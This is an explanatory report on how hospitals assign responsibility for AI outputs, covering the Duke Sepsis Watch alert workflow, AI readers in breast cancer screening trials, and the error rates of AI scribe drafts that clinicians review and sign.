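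The alerts that went to two people may also have concerned harder cases. *Notification of abnormal lab test results* (2010), a study of 1,163 alerts about laboratory tests, found that the odds of missed follow-up were about seven times as high for results that pointed to a new diagnosis as for those that concerned a known one (odds ratio 7.35, 4.16 to 12.97). Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of scan but not for whether the finding was new. If covering doctors and specialists order more of the tests that reveal new problems, that could explain much of the association with double alerts. A hospital would have to assign second alerts at random to separate the two explanations.

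Follow-up was much better when radiologists also telephoned. Among patients who weren't later admitted to hospital, clinicians missed 3 of 206 results when the radiologist had spoken to someone, and 84 of 745 when there was only an electronic alert. A caller knows immediately whether someone has taken the message. But radiologists were only required to call about emergencies, which clinicians would be unlikely to forget anyway, so the study can't show that calling about a suspicious shadow on a lung would work as well.

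### Who answers for a sepsis score

Somebody had ordered each of the scans in Houston, so there was at least one obvious person to ask about the result. When an AI scores every patient in an emergency department, there is no obvious person to ask about a score unless the hospital appoints one.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina did this for Sepsis Watch, which it launched in November 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment lowers the risk of death. Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the hospital's definition of sepsis.

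*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital decided who should get the sepsis score. An earlier warning system had worn staff out with alarms without improving patients' outcomes, so the project team chose not to alert emergency department staff directly. Instead, a nurse on the rapid response team, which helps deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, watches the scores on a tablet from elsewhere in the building. A black card marks a patient who meets the definition of sepsis, and a red card marks one at high risk.

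The nurse reads these patients' charts and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor in the emergency department, about each patient. The attending decides whether the patient probably has sepsis, and the nurse can't put anyone on the treatment list without the attending's own review. Emergency staff carry out all tests and treatment. The nurse tracks the steps due within three and six hours and calls again if any are outstanding.

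A nurse using the application can set aside patients who need no further evaluation. In the first version, a patient who was "snoozed" disappeared from the screen for 12 hours. The designers replaced this with a list of screened patients that stays visible, so a nurse on the next shift can see whom her colleague set aside and check them again.

### What happened on the telephone

Everyone at Duke had a clear job on paper. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019 about how it worked. The nurses were uncomfortable judging patients on very little information, and often waited for more to appear in the record before they called the attending doctor. If the attending was busy resuscitating someone, the nurse might wait an hour or two to get through. Since the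 model predicts only four hours ahead, that wait could use up a quarter to a half of the warning time.

The call didn't always reach the people who would act on it, either. One attending said that the resident and the bedside nurse were each on their own rounds, and that tracking them both down would be burdensome. A rapid response nurse said it was hard to press for antibiotics with doctors who didn't know her or what she did. Armitage's interviewees had described the same deference in double-checks, and a clear job description doesn't remove it.

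Some doctors were unhappy with the calls. One described every call as an interruption, and a less useful one when it contained nothing new. Another had noticed that a call from Sepsis Watch would come about an hour after the doctor ordered blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood. By then the doctor had already considered infection and decided it wasn't worrying enough for full sepsis treatment.

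That complaint points to a weakness in the model as a second checker. Sendak and colleagues confirm that its inputs include treatments and tests that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, such as antibiotics and a blood test for lactate. The researchers included these inputs because they made the predictions more accurate. But the score therefore partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion, so it isn't an independent opinion. The patients who most need a second checker are those whose doctor suspects nothing, and the model has less information about them. The model's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this weakness, so the hospital would have to measure how often the model identifies patients with sepsis before anyone has ordered a test for infection.

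One doctor told the interviewers that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. The model may have scored them as low-risk, or a nurse may have been waiting for more information or trying to get through. A doctor in the emergency department can't tell which of these happened. A doctor who assumes that no call means the software and the nurse have both cleared the patient would be making much the same mistake as the nurse at UCSF.

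It is unclear whether doctors relax in this way. In the interviews, they said Sepsis Watch had made the department more vigilant, and one described picturing the team looking down from upstairs and expecting a call from them. This resembles the Berlin experiments, where people who expected individual feedback kept checking. But people are poor judges of their own vigilance, and nobody measured whether these doctors found more cases of sepsis without prompting than before.

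Most of this evidence also comes from people close to the system. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop it, and the researchers worked at Duke. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), another paper on Sepsis Watch, notes that Duke's health system paid for the development, while outside foundations paid for a separate qualitative evaluation by Data & Society, a research institute. The interviews are still useful evidence of the system's problems, because developers have little reason to invent complaints about their own system.

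### One responder or several

A different sepsis model, described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, gives nurses more power to dismiss a warning. Its alerts go to nurses because they open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency doctor with 15 to 20 patients may not open the chart that would show the alert. The nurse then decides whether to tell the doctor, and nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts.

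Patients whose alerts reached a doctor were more likely to get antibiotics on time, and the researchers suggest this may help explain a fall in deaths. But the nurses may have passed on the most obvious cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway. At Duke, the nurse has to call about every high-risk patient, even if she thinks the model is wrong. Where nurses choose which alerts to pass on, doctors are interrupted less, but nearly half the alerts end with a nurse's decision. The 55% figure doesn't show how many of the patients she didn't mention had sepsis. If the alert appears to any nurse who opens the chart, no particular nurse is responsible for it, so two nurses could each leave it to the other.

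Naming one responder removes the temptation to leave an alert to someone else, but it can also create a sequence in which every person has to act. In a hypothetical example, if the nurse at Duke passed on 90% of the real cases and the attending acted on 90% of those, together they would catch 81%. If the software instead alerted two doctors directly and they responded independently, they would also catch about 81% even if each acted on only 56% of the cases. Alerting several people therefore isn't always a mistake, but it becomes one when sharing the alert makes each person much less likely to respond, or when they all ignore the same cases.

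No study described here directly compares alerts sent to a named responder with alerts sent to a group. The Houston alerts concerned outpatients who needed attention within weeks, while Sepsis Watch concerns patients who may need it within hours, so the better approach for one could be wrong for the other. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, which reviewed studies published from 2010 to May 2025, gives no average effect for either approach because the studies differed too much in design, setting and what they measured to be combined. For example, some counted deaths, while others counted how often staff responded to an alert.

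Still, naming a responder helps because the hospital then knows whom to call if nobody acts. When two people have an alert and neither has answered, a manager can't tell whether one of them is dealing with it. Singh and colleagues recommended that hospitals publish a policy on who must act on an abnormal result. They also wanted an unopened alert to stay on the screen until the clinician had signed it and recorded what she had done. The second measure would have helped with the 71 alerts in Houston that someone opened but nobody followed up, if opening an alert no longer made it disappear.

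Neither measure helps while the responsible person is busy with another emergency. For urgent alerts, a hospital could name a deputy who receives the alert only if the first person hasn't answered within a set time. The deputy would then know that nobody else had taken the case, which someone alerted at the same time as a colleague wouldn't know. At Duke, the nurse who waited an hour or two for the attending seems to have had nobody else to call.

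## When AI becomes a reader in breast screening

Breast screening offers the best measurements of what happens when AI takes over part of a formal double-check. Readers record a decision about every woman, and many of the cancers they miss come to light within a few years. Researchers can count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screen and the next one due, across a whole population. A hospital, by contrast, may never hear about a dosing error that harmed nobody.

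### Three ways to read a mammogram

In standard double reading, two people examine a woman's mammograms, one after the other, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Some British centres send only disagreements to arbitration, while others send every case in which either reader wants to recall the woman. The arbitrators can see both opinions and overrule either reader. If both readers think the images are normal, nobody else examines them.

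The second reading often isn't independent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five NHS screening services. At four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision and so could be influenced by it. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, surveyed British screening units and recommended hiding the first decision from the second reader, because this gives the best insight into how each reader performs.

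*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that, in Danish records from 2014 to 2018, first readers alone detected 63.7% of cancers, and double reading with arbitration detected 73.9%. If two such readers missed cancers independently, together they would detect 87%. Part of the gap may arise because the total includes cancers diagnosed up to two years later, some of which would have been invisible to both readers.

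AI can replace the second reader. A person reads the images and the software analyses them separately. If the results differ, human arbitrators decide, so the AI can't overrule the first reader. If both readings are normal, the case closes after only one person has looked at the images.

AI can also sort the images before anyone reads them. It gives each woman's images a risk score, which determines whether one radiologist reads them or two but does not count towards the decision on whether to recall her.

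| | Two human readers | AI as second reader | AI sorts the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each reader sees | The second reader often sees the first one's decision | The AI analyses the images without the first reader's opinion | Radiologists see the AI score; a second radiologist may also see the first one's opinion |
| Who can overrule whom | Arbitrators can overrule either reader | Arbitrators can overrule the first reader or the AI | Radiologists can overrule the AI, and can refer a case to colleagues |
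| Images that only one person examines | None | Those that don't go to arbitration, about 88% in the NHS study described below | Those with lower scores, about 90% in the Swedish trial |

### The Swedish trial

The largest test of sorting by AI is MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden that analysed 105,915 women. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report that a commercial system called Transpara gave each woman's images a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

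The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had to examine the images before they switched the marks on. This let them form their own view of where a cancer might be, although they already knew how suspicious the software rated the case. At a score of 10, the second radiologist also saw the first one's assessment. The radiologists were instructed to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

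The table combines screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with later results on interval cancers from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
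|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

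Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The effect on interval cancers is less certain, with a ratio of 0.88 between the AI group and the comparison group and a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, and the upper limit of the interval fell within that margin, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

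Sensitivity did improve significantly, but it can rise even when the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. The percentages imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78%, because screening found so many more cancers. Some of those extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screen, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about the second possibility, as they found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and they saw no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer.

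### Why fewer readings can find more cancers

The trial removed second readings mainly where they were least likely to find cancer. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies of the same software version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If 87% also applied to the AI group, the radiologists found cancer in about one in 18 women with a score of 10 and about one in 1,100 of the rest.

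We can estimate how many cancers the missing second readings would have found. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 in a group the size of MASAI's AI group. If 13% of those cancers had scores below 10, dropping the second reading would miss about three. But cancers that only a second reader catches are probably harder to see and may be more like interval cancers, about 55% of which scored below 10 in the earlier studies. At that rate, dropping it would miss about 13.

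Either loss is small beside a net gain of 76. The gain must have come from other parts of the arrangement, such as the marks, the scores and the instruction to recall women with the very highest scores, although the trial can't show how much each contributed. Experiments in which doctors follow bad advice show how relying on AI can do harm, but the radiologists in this trial seem to have benefited from good advice far more often than they were misled.

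An update to the AI model can change which mammograms get only one reader, even if the hospital's rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that an older version of a model gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update would therefore send more of the cancers people can already find to two readers, but few more of the ones they tend to miss.

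### How carefully did the radiologists look?

MASAI compared two whole arrangements for reading screening images. Radiologists in the AI group had different information and instructions, and usually no second reader. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The same 16 radiologists served both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. They always knew which group they were reading for, and two of them were also among the trial's researchers.

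A radiologist reading alone might take more care because nobody would catch her mistake. In the Berlin control room, people working alone checked more than people with partners. But the radiologist might instead take less care because a score of 2 had already indicated that the images were probably normal. The trial's results are compatible with either possibility.

Suppose low scores did make the radiologists careless. If 13% of the 338 cancers found in the AI group had scores below 10, the radiologists found about 44 low-scoring cancers. These might have been nearly all the visible ones, or the radiologists might have found only 44 of 66 and missed 22 through carelessness. Even then, the AI group would have found 76 more cancers than the control group.

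Some of the missed cancers would turn up later as interval cancers, but counting them can't show which ones a careful reader would have seen. According to Lång and colleagues, 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs when the earlier mammogram is re-examined. Radiologists could review the earlier images in both groups, without knowing the AI score or the outcome, to find how many visible cancers the readers had missed at each score. Reading times alone would not be enough, because the students who followed the robot inspector looked for about as long as the others and still missed more defects.

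### What arbitrators did with the AI's decisions

When AI replaces the second reader, human arbitrators have to decide whether to accept its reading. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this with old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Google's software could read the images of 45,602 of them. For each woman, the researchers compared the original pair of human readers with the original first reader paired with the AI. Each centre's usual rules determined which cases went to arbitration. Working two at a time, 22 experienced readers made new decisions on 8,732 cases across both arms of the study.

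The arbitrators looked at the current images and any from the previous screen. They then saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's result together, with boxes drawn around suspicious areas. They could not see how confident the AI was or why it had marked an area.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Both AI results met the study's standard of no more than five percentage points worse than two human readers. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer over 39 months of follow-up, including those that appeared between screens or at the next one. The counts below come from the study's percentages. "Before" means that at least one reader, human or AI, wanted to recall the woman.

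| When doctors found the cancer | Women | Two human readers: before → after arbitration | Human and AI: before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 → 347 | 473 → 356 |

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in detecting cancer. Before arbitration, the human-AI pairs picked out 124 of the women whose cancers doctors found only later, compared with 51 for the human pairs. Arbitrators kept 31 of the 124 and 21 of the 51. Kelly and colleagues' estimate that AI could raise cancer detection by 17.7% is too optimistic as a forecast for a real service because they calculated it before arbitration.

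Warren and colleagues report that arbitrators overruled 93 recall decisions in which the AI had correctly flagged a woman who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen.

But arbitrators also rejected 2,307 of the 3,124 mistaken AI recalls they reviewed. About 96% of their decisions to overrule the AI were right. They upheld the other 817 mistaken recalls, which in a live service would have meant further tests for women without cancer. Rejecting every AI recall would have avoided those tests but missed the cancers that only the AI had flagged.

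### Were the 93 decisions human errors?

The AI could correctly flag a woman but mark the wrong place. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of them the AI had not marked the cancer. An arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious inside the AI's box in these cases was judging that area correctly, even though the woman had a cancer elsewhere or developed one later. The AI marked only the cancer in 24 cases, marked the cancer and other areas in 20, and found one of the woman's cancers but missed another in the remaining four.

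Some of the AI's early calls may also have been right by chance. The 3,124 mistaken recalls amount to about 7% of the women who remained free of cancer. Flagging 7% of the women with later cancers at random would have picked out about 26 of them. The AI flagged about 105, so it clearly detected something real, but perhaps a quarter of those flags owed nothing to a visible cancer.

The arbitrators could compare a woman's images with those from an earlier screen, if she had any, but the AI didn't analyse earlier images. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. The arbitrators may have dismissed a spot because it had not changed. This is usually sensible, since harmless features often stay the same for years, but it can miss a slow-growing cancer.

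They may also have been more willing to dismiss software than a colleague, even when the software was right. Warren's figures can't show whether this happened, because the cancers that only the AI flagged were probably harder to see than those a person had flagged. Researchers could test it by showing arbitrators the same boxes and varying whether the arbitrators believed a person or a machine had drawn them.

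Replacing the second reader with AI also gives arbitrators more work. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number of arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, which already arbitrated every recall, it rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Warren and colleagues still estimate savings in reading time of 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But some services let radiographers read images but not arbitrate, so part of the saving could become extra work for a smaller group of senior staff.

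### Would the first reader change?

The first readers in the London study had made their decisions years earlier, when a human colleague was due to read after them. The study therefore couldn't show whether they would read more or less carefully if AI took the colleague's place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. This study has the same limitation. It compared different combinations of readers on the same images, so the radiologists were not working in a service where AI had already replaced a colleague.

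A rough calculation suggests how many more cancers could be missed if first readers became less careful. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI detected 91.3% of the cancers that human screening had found. At that rate, it would have missed about 31 of the 352 such cancers in the London study. The first reader and the AI together missed only three, so the first reader alone would have caught about 28. If first readers became 10% less likely to spot a cancer, a drop like the one among nurses who knew that a colleague would check after them, they would miss about three of those 28. With the 25% drop from the Berlin experiments, they would miss about seven.

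If the first reader missed one of the other cancers, the AI would in most cases still send it to arbitration. But the arbitrators would see that a colleague had judged the images normal, and they might agree with her, so the total loss could exceed seven cancers. The AI arm found only nine more cancers than the human arm, so it could lose that advantage if the first reader became even moderately less careful. The first reader would have to become much less careful to make the arrangement five percentage points worse than two human readers.

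### AI after two human readers

A Scottish evaluation called GEMINI kept both human readers and used AI as an extra check. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area in 2023. Two people read every woman's images, and a third settled disagreements. None of them could see the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers looked at her images again, this time with the AI's marks.

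This happened 1,345 times. The senior readers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had already found 106 other cancers. Four of the 11 women had been through ordinary arbitration, so at least three people had looked at their images without recalling them. Because nobody saw the AI's result until the routine decision was final, the AI couldn't have misled the first readers about a particular case. But they knew the study was going on, and de Vries and colleagues think this may have improved their reading.

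The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the reviews. De Vries and colleagues take this speed as a sign that the readers could judge the AI critically and override it quickly. But people also work this way when they have seen too many false alarms. The quick reviews did find three of the 11 cancers, so they were more than a formality. In over half of the cases they dismissed, the readers said the images had not changed noticeably since the last screen.

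Three years of follow-up will show how many of the 1,290 women not recalled in Aberdeen developed cancer. In London, about 3% of the women whom arbitrators cleared against the AI's advice were later found to have cancer. The same share in Aberdeen would be about 40 women, although the software and the selection of cases were different.

GEMINI also used the AI's hidden results to simulate ways of saving work. In the main simulation, AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman didn't need recall, and senior readers still reviewed the extra cases it flagged. This still detected all 11 extra cancers and cut human readings by 31% if one person did each extra review, or by 19% if three did, as on some of the actual panels. The simulation also assumed that people would read just as well when AI replaced some of their colleagues' readings.

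In the live evaluation, the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI because old code ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. This did no harm in Aberdeen, where two people were reading everything anyway. If the AI had been the second reader, those women would have had only one reading unless someone noticed. MASAI had a rule that radiologists went back to standard reading when the software failed, as it did on 342 women's images.

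### Who signs the result

AI is already used outside trials in some clinics in the United States and Hungary and in the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, according to De Vries and colleagues. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Danish screening introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, while readers' workload fell by a third. These results are encouraging, but other things may have changed over the same period, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

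The same review describes a German study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists to interpret the images, so a clinic can give its radiologists AI but can't count it as one of the two. The NHS programme also requires two human readers, so a British hospital could not adopt the London arrangement on its own authority.

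Under the different rule used in MASAI, one radiologist's decision was enough for about nine women in ten, unless that radiologist referred the case to colleagues, and the AI never made the final decision. The radiologist who reads a low-scoring image therefore knows that the decision is theirs. But a doctor who receives the result might still assume that two people have looked at the image, when only one may have.

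British screening records weren't set up for an AI reader either when Kelly and colleagues did their study. The national software couldn't automatically enter the AI's results, and it required a reason for every recall, which the AI didn't provide. Eight of the nine services they interviewed relied on paper to show which reading step came next, and staff valued the paper as a safeguard against sending out the wrong result.

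A record would also need to include the AI's settings on the day it read the images. Kelly and colleagues ran the software in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting care. They had chosen its recall threshold using images from about 2016. In its first weeks, the software flagged 11% to 12% of women, while human first readers recalled 4% to 5%. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, so two women with similar images could have had different AI results a few weeks apart.

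## AI-written notes and messages that a clinician signs

A colleague who reads a doctor's note can't go back to the consultation it describes, whereas a second radiologist can look at the same mammogram as the first. Usually only the doctor and the patient know what they said to each other, so when software drafts the note, the doctor's review before signing is often the only check by a professional who knows what the note should contain.

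### From conversation to signed text

An ambient scribe usually drafts the note in sections, such as the patient's history, the examination and the plan, for the doctor to correct and sign. Similar software drafts hospital discharge summaries and replies to messages patients send through an online portal. Other people then act on the text. A nurse may give a treatment because it is in the note, a family doctor may continue the plan in a discharge summary, and a patient may follow the advice in a reply.

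A doctor can sign an AI-written draft without recalling the visit, which she would have to do to write the note herself.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation is not regulated as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors volunteered to try an AI scribe and used it for 7,545 notes. They reviewed 356 of the drafts it wrote for them and scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

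| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Something invented | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something from the visit wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Biased wording or selection | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error with a score of 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which nobody had proposed, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common error, but invented details were about twice as likely to be serious. The doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed omissions because they had forgotten the omitted facts.

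Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, 102 from research collections and 40 they had written themselves, through three commercial scribes. One AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors. It and a second model then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. After this process, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have prevented some invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors, the figure was 24.8%.

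Two doctors reviewed samples of the errors that the models had upheld or rejected. Between them they agreed with 32 of the 33 upheld errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones to be real. Either the models wrongly rejected many errors, or doctors tend to accept any supposed error they are shown. When Fox and colleagues varied the reviewing models and their instructions on a sample of notes, the share found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital that compares two suppliers' error rates therefore learns little unless both used the same standard.

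Error figures also depend on whether they count sentences, notes or products. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study that found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. If errors fell independently at that rate, a note of 25 sentences would have a 31% chance of containing at least one, which is close to one note in three. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that 9 of 20 approved scribes invented content in tests, but that count doesn't measure how often any of them would do so.

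These error rates are all for drafts. The rate in signed notes depends on how many errors doctors catch, and could be much lower.

### Why a missing fact is harder to notice

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), doctors in training read 11 scripted visits aloud while two commercial AI scribes listened. The doctors then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. One draft, for example, described an ear examination without recording which ear. Biro points out that a doctor can recognise a false statement when she reads it, but has to remember a missing one unaided. These doctors had just read the script, whereas a doctor who reviews her notes at the end of a clinic has seen several other patients in between.

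Some false statements in AI-written notes are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". Others sound plausible. Two of the products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, and one recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it. A doctor could recognize either error, but only if she reads the sentence as a claim to verify, not as familiar filler.

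AI checkers have the same difficulty with missing facts. Fox and colleagues report results from a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which language models compared notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling sound notes from notes with added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. According to the companion paper, the remedy that worked was to take the facts from the consultation one at a time and ask whether the note contained each.

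A doctor could do something similar. She could list her diagnosis, any change of medicine, the patient's allergies and the warning signs she mentioned, and then look for each in the AI's draft. She would be checking for specific items instead of trying to notice what is missing. Like the prompts in Liu and Wu's experiment, the list works only if she writes it before she sees the draft.

A fact can also be in the note but in the wrong place. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 possible omissions that their models had rejected, and found that 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. It is fair not to count these as omissions from the note as a whole, but a nurse who reads only the line for allergies would miss an allergy recorded elsewhere.

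### What doctors change before they sign

Doctors at Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, though the average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Those notes may still have been read, since 68% of the drafts that doctors rated had nothing wrong with them, so many would have needed no changes. Heavy editing doesn't prove a careful check either, because a doctor can rewrite the style of a paragraph and leave the wrong dose in it.

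In an emergency department, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none (*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*). This suggests that they notice when something is missing, though much of what they added may have been test results or examination findings that nobody had said aloud, which doctors would expect to supply themselves. The near absence of deletions could mean that the drafts contained few false statements or that doctors left false statements in.

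Some edits clearly prevent errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Medicines featured in 27.3% of the edits. In one example, a doctor changed "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, to 500 mg. But the researchers chose only notes that someone had edited, and comparing the draft with the final text can't reveal an error that is in both.

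Doctors' edits don't necessarily improve an AI-written note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed patients in simulated consultations and drafted notes, and doctors then reviewed its work. The doctors thought they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances, but independent evaluators who compared the notes before and after editing found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. Many of the edits only shortened the text, and the drafts may also have been good enough to leave little room for improvement.

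Claims that AI saves time can leave out the time clinicians spend reviewing its notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes that 164 emergency clinicians wrote with and without AI. Their median active editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 minutes without, a difference that could easily be chance. They typed less with AI, so they may have spent more of that time reading, but the timings don't show whether they were checking facts or tidying prose. In a small primary care study, *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, review took 15.2% of the length of the consultation, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit, which is enough time to read a short note but far too little to replay the conversation.

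### Replies to patients

A reply to a patient goes straight to someone who may be unable to judge it. If the draft omits the advice to call an ambulance for new chest pain, the patient doesn't know that anything is missing.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied 1,570 AI drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians used only 132. An AI checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they didn't, so clinicians seem to have rejected many of the worst drafts. They avoided drafts that didn't answer the question or greeted the patient by the wrong name. But failures to direct a patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used.

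Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, in which obvious faults deter clinicians from using a draft but subtle omissions go unnoticed. It fits what Biro says about recall, but the evidence is weak. A difference of 1.1 points amounts to one or two of the 132 messages. The AI checker was also unreliable. On 100 drafts that a doctor also reviewed, more than half of the specific errors it reported didn't match the doctor's labels. It examined the drafts and not the replies that patients received, so it couldn't detect whether clinicians had added the missing advice before sending.

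*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few AI-drafted replies and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. Low use limits the danger for now, because a clinician who ignores the draft writes the reply herself. That could change as drafts improve, because clinicians will use more of them and have less practice at finding faults.

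How a clinician edits an AI draft also matters. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye specialists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The specialists wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and for others told the AI what to change. Instructing the AI took less effort but introduced errors. A doctor who has already checked a draft may reread only the part she asked the AI to revise and miss a change elsewhere.

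### A wrong dose and a missing allergy

Two errors that Fox and colleagues found show what can happen after signing. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The draft gave the dose as "500mg up to four times daily", half the maximum the doctor had stated. In another, the patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the draft recorded a prescription and no allergy information.

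These errors were in test notes that no clinic used. Suppose that both had been in the draft note for a patient who was allergic to penicillin, and that her doctor had signed it.

| Reader | The halved dose | The missing allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who signs | Can recognise it if she remembers what she said | Has to remember the allergy without a prompt |
| Nurse | Sees an ordinary dose, with nothing to question | Can ask the patient before giving an antibiotic |
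| Pharmacist | Can compare the note with the prescription if the doctor wrote it separately | Can look at the allergy list in the patient's record, or ask her |
| Writer of the next summary | Repeats the lower dose | Has no allergy to repeat |

The pharmacist's chance of finding the wrong dose depends on the prescription and the note being written independently. If the doctor typed the prescription herself, it is for 1,000 mg while the note lists 500 mg, so someone may ask why they differ. If the hospital had the software fill in the prescription from the draft note to save typing, the two would match and the pharmacist would have no discrepancy to notice.

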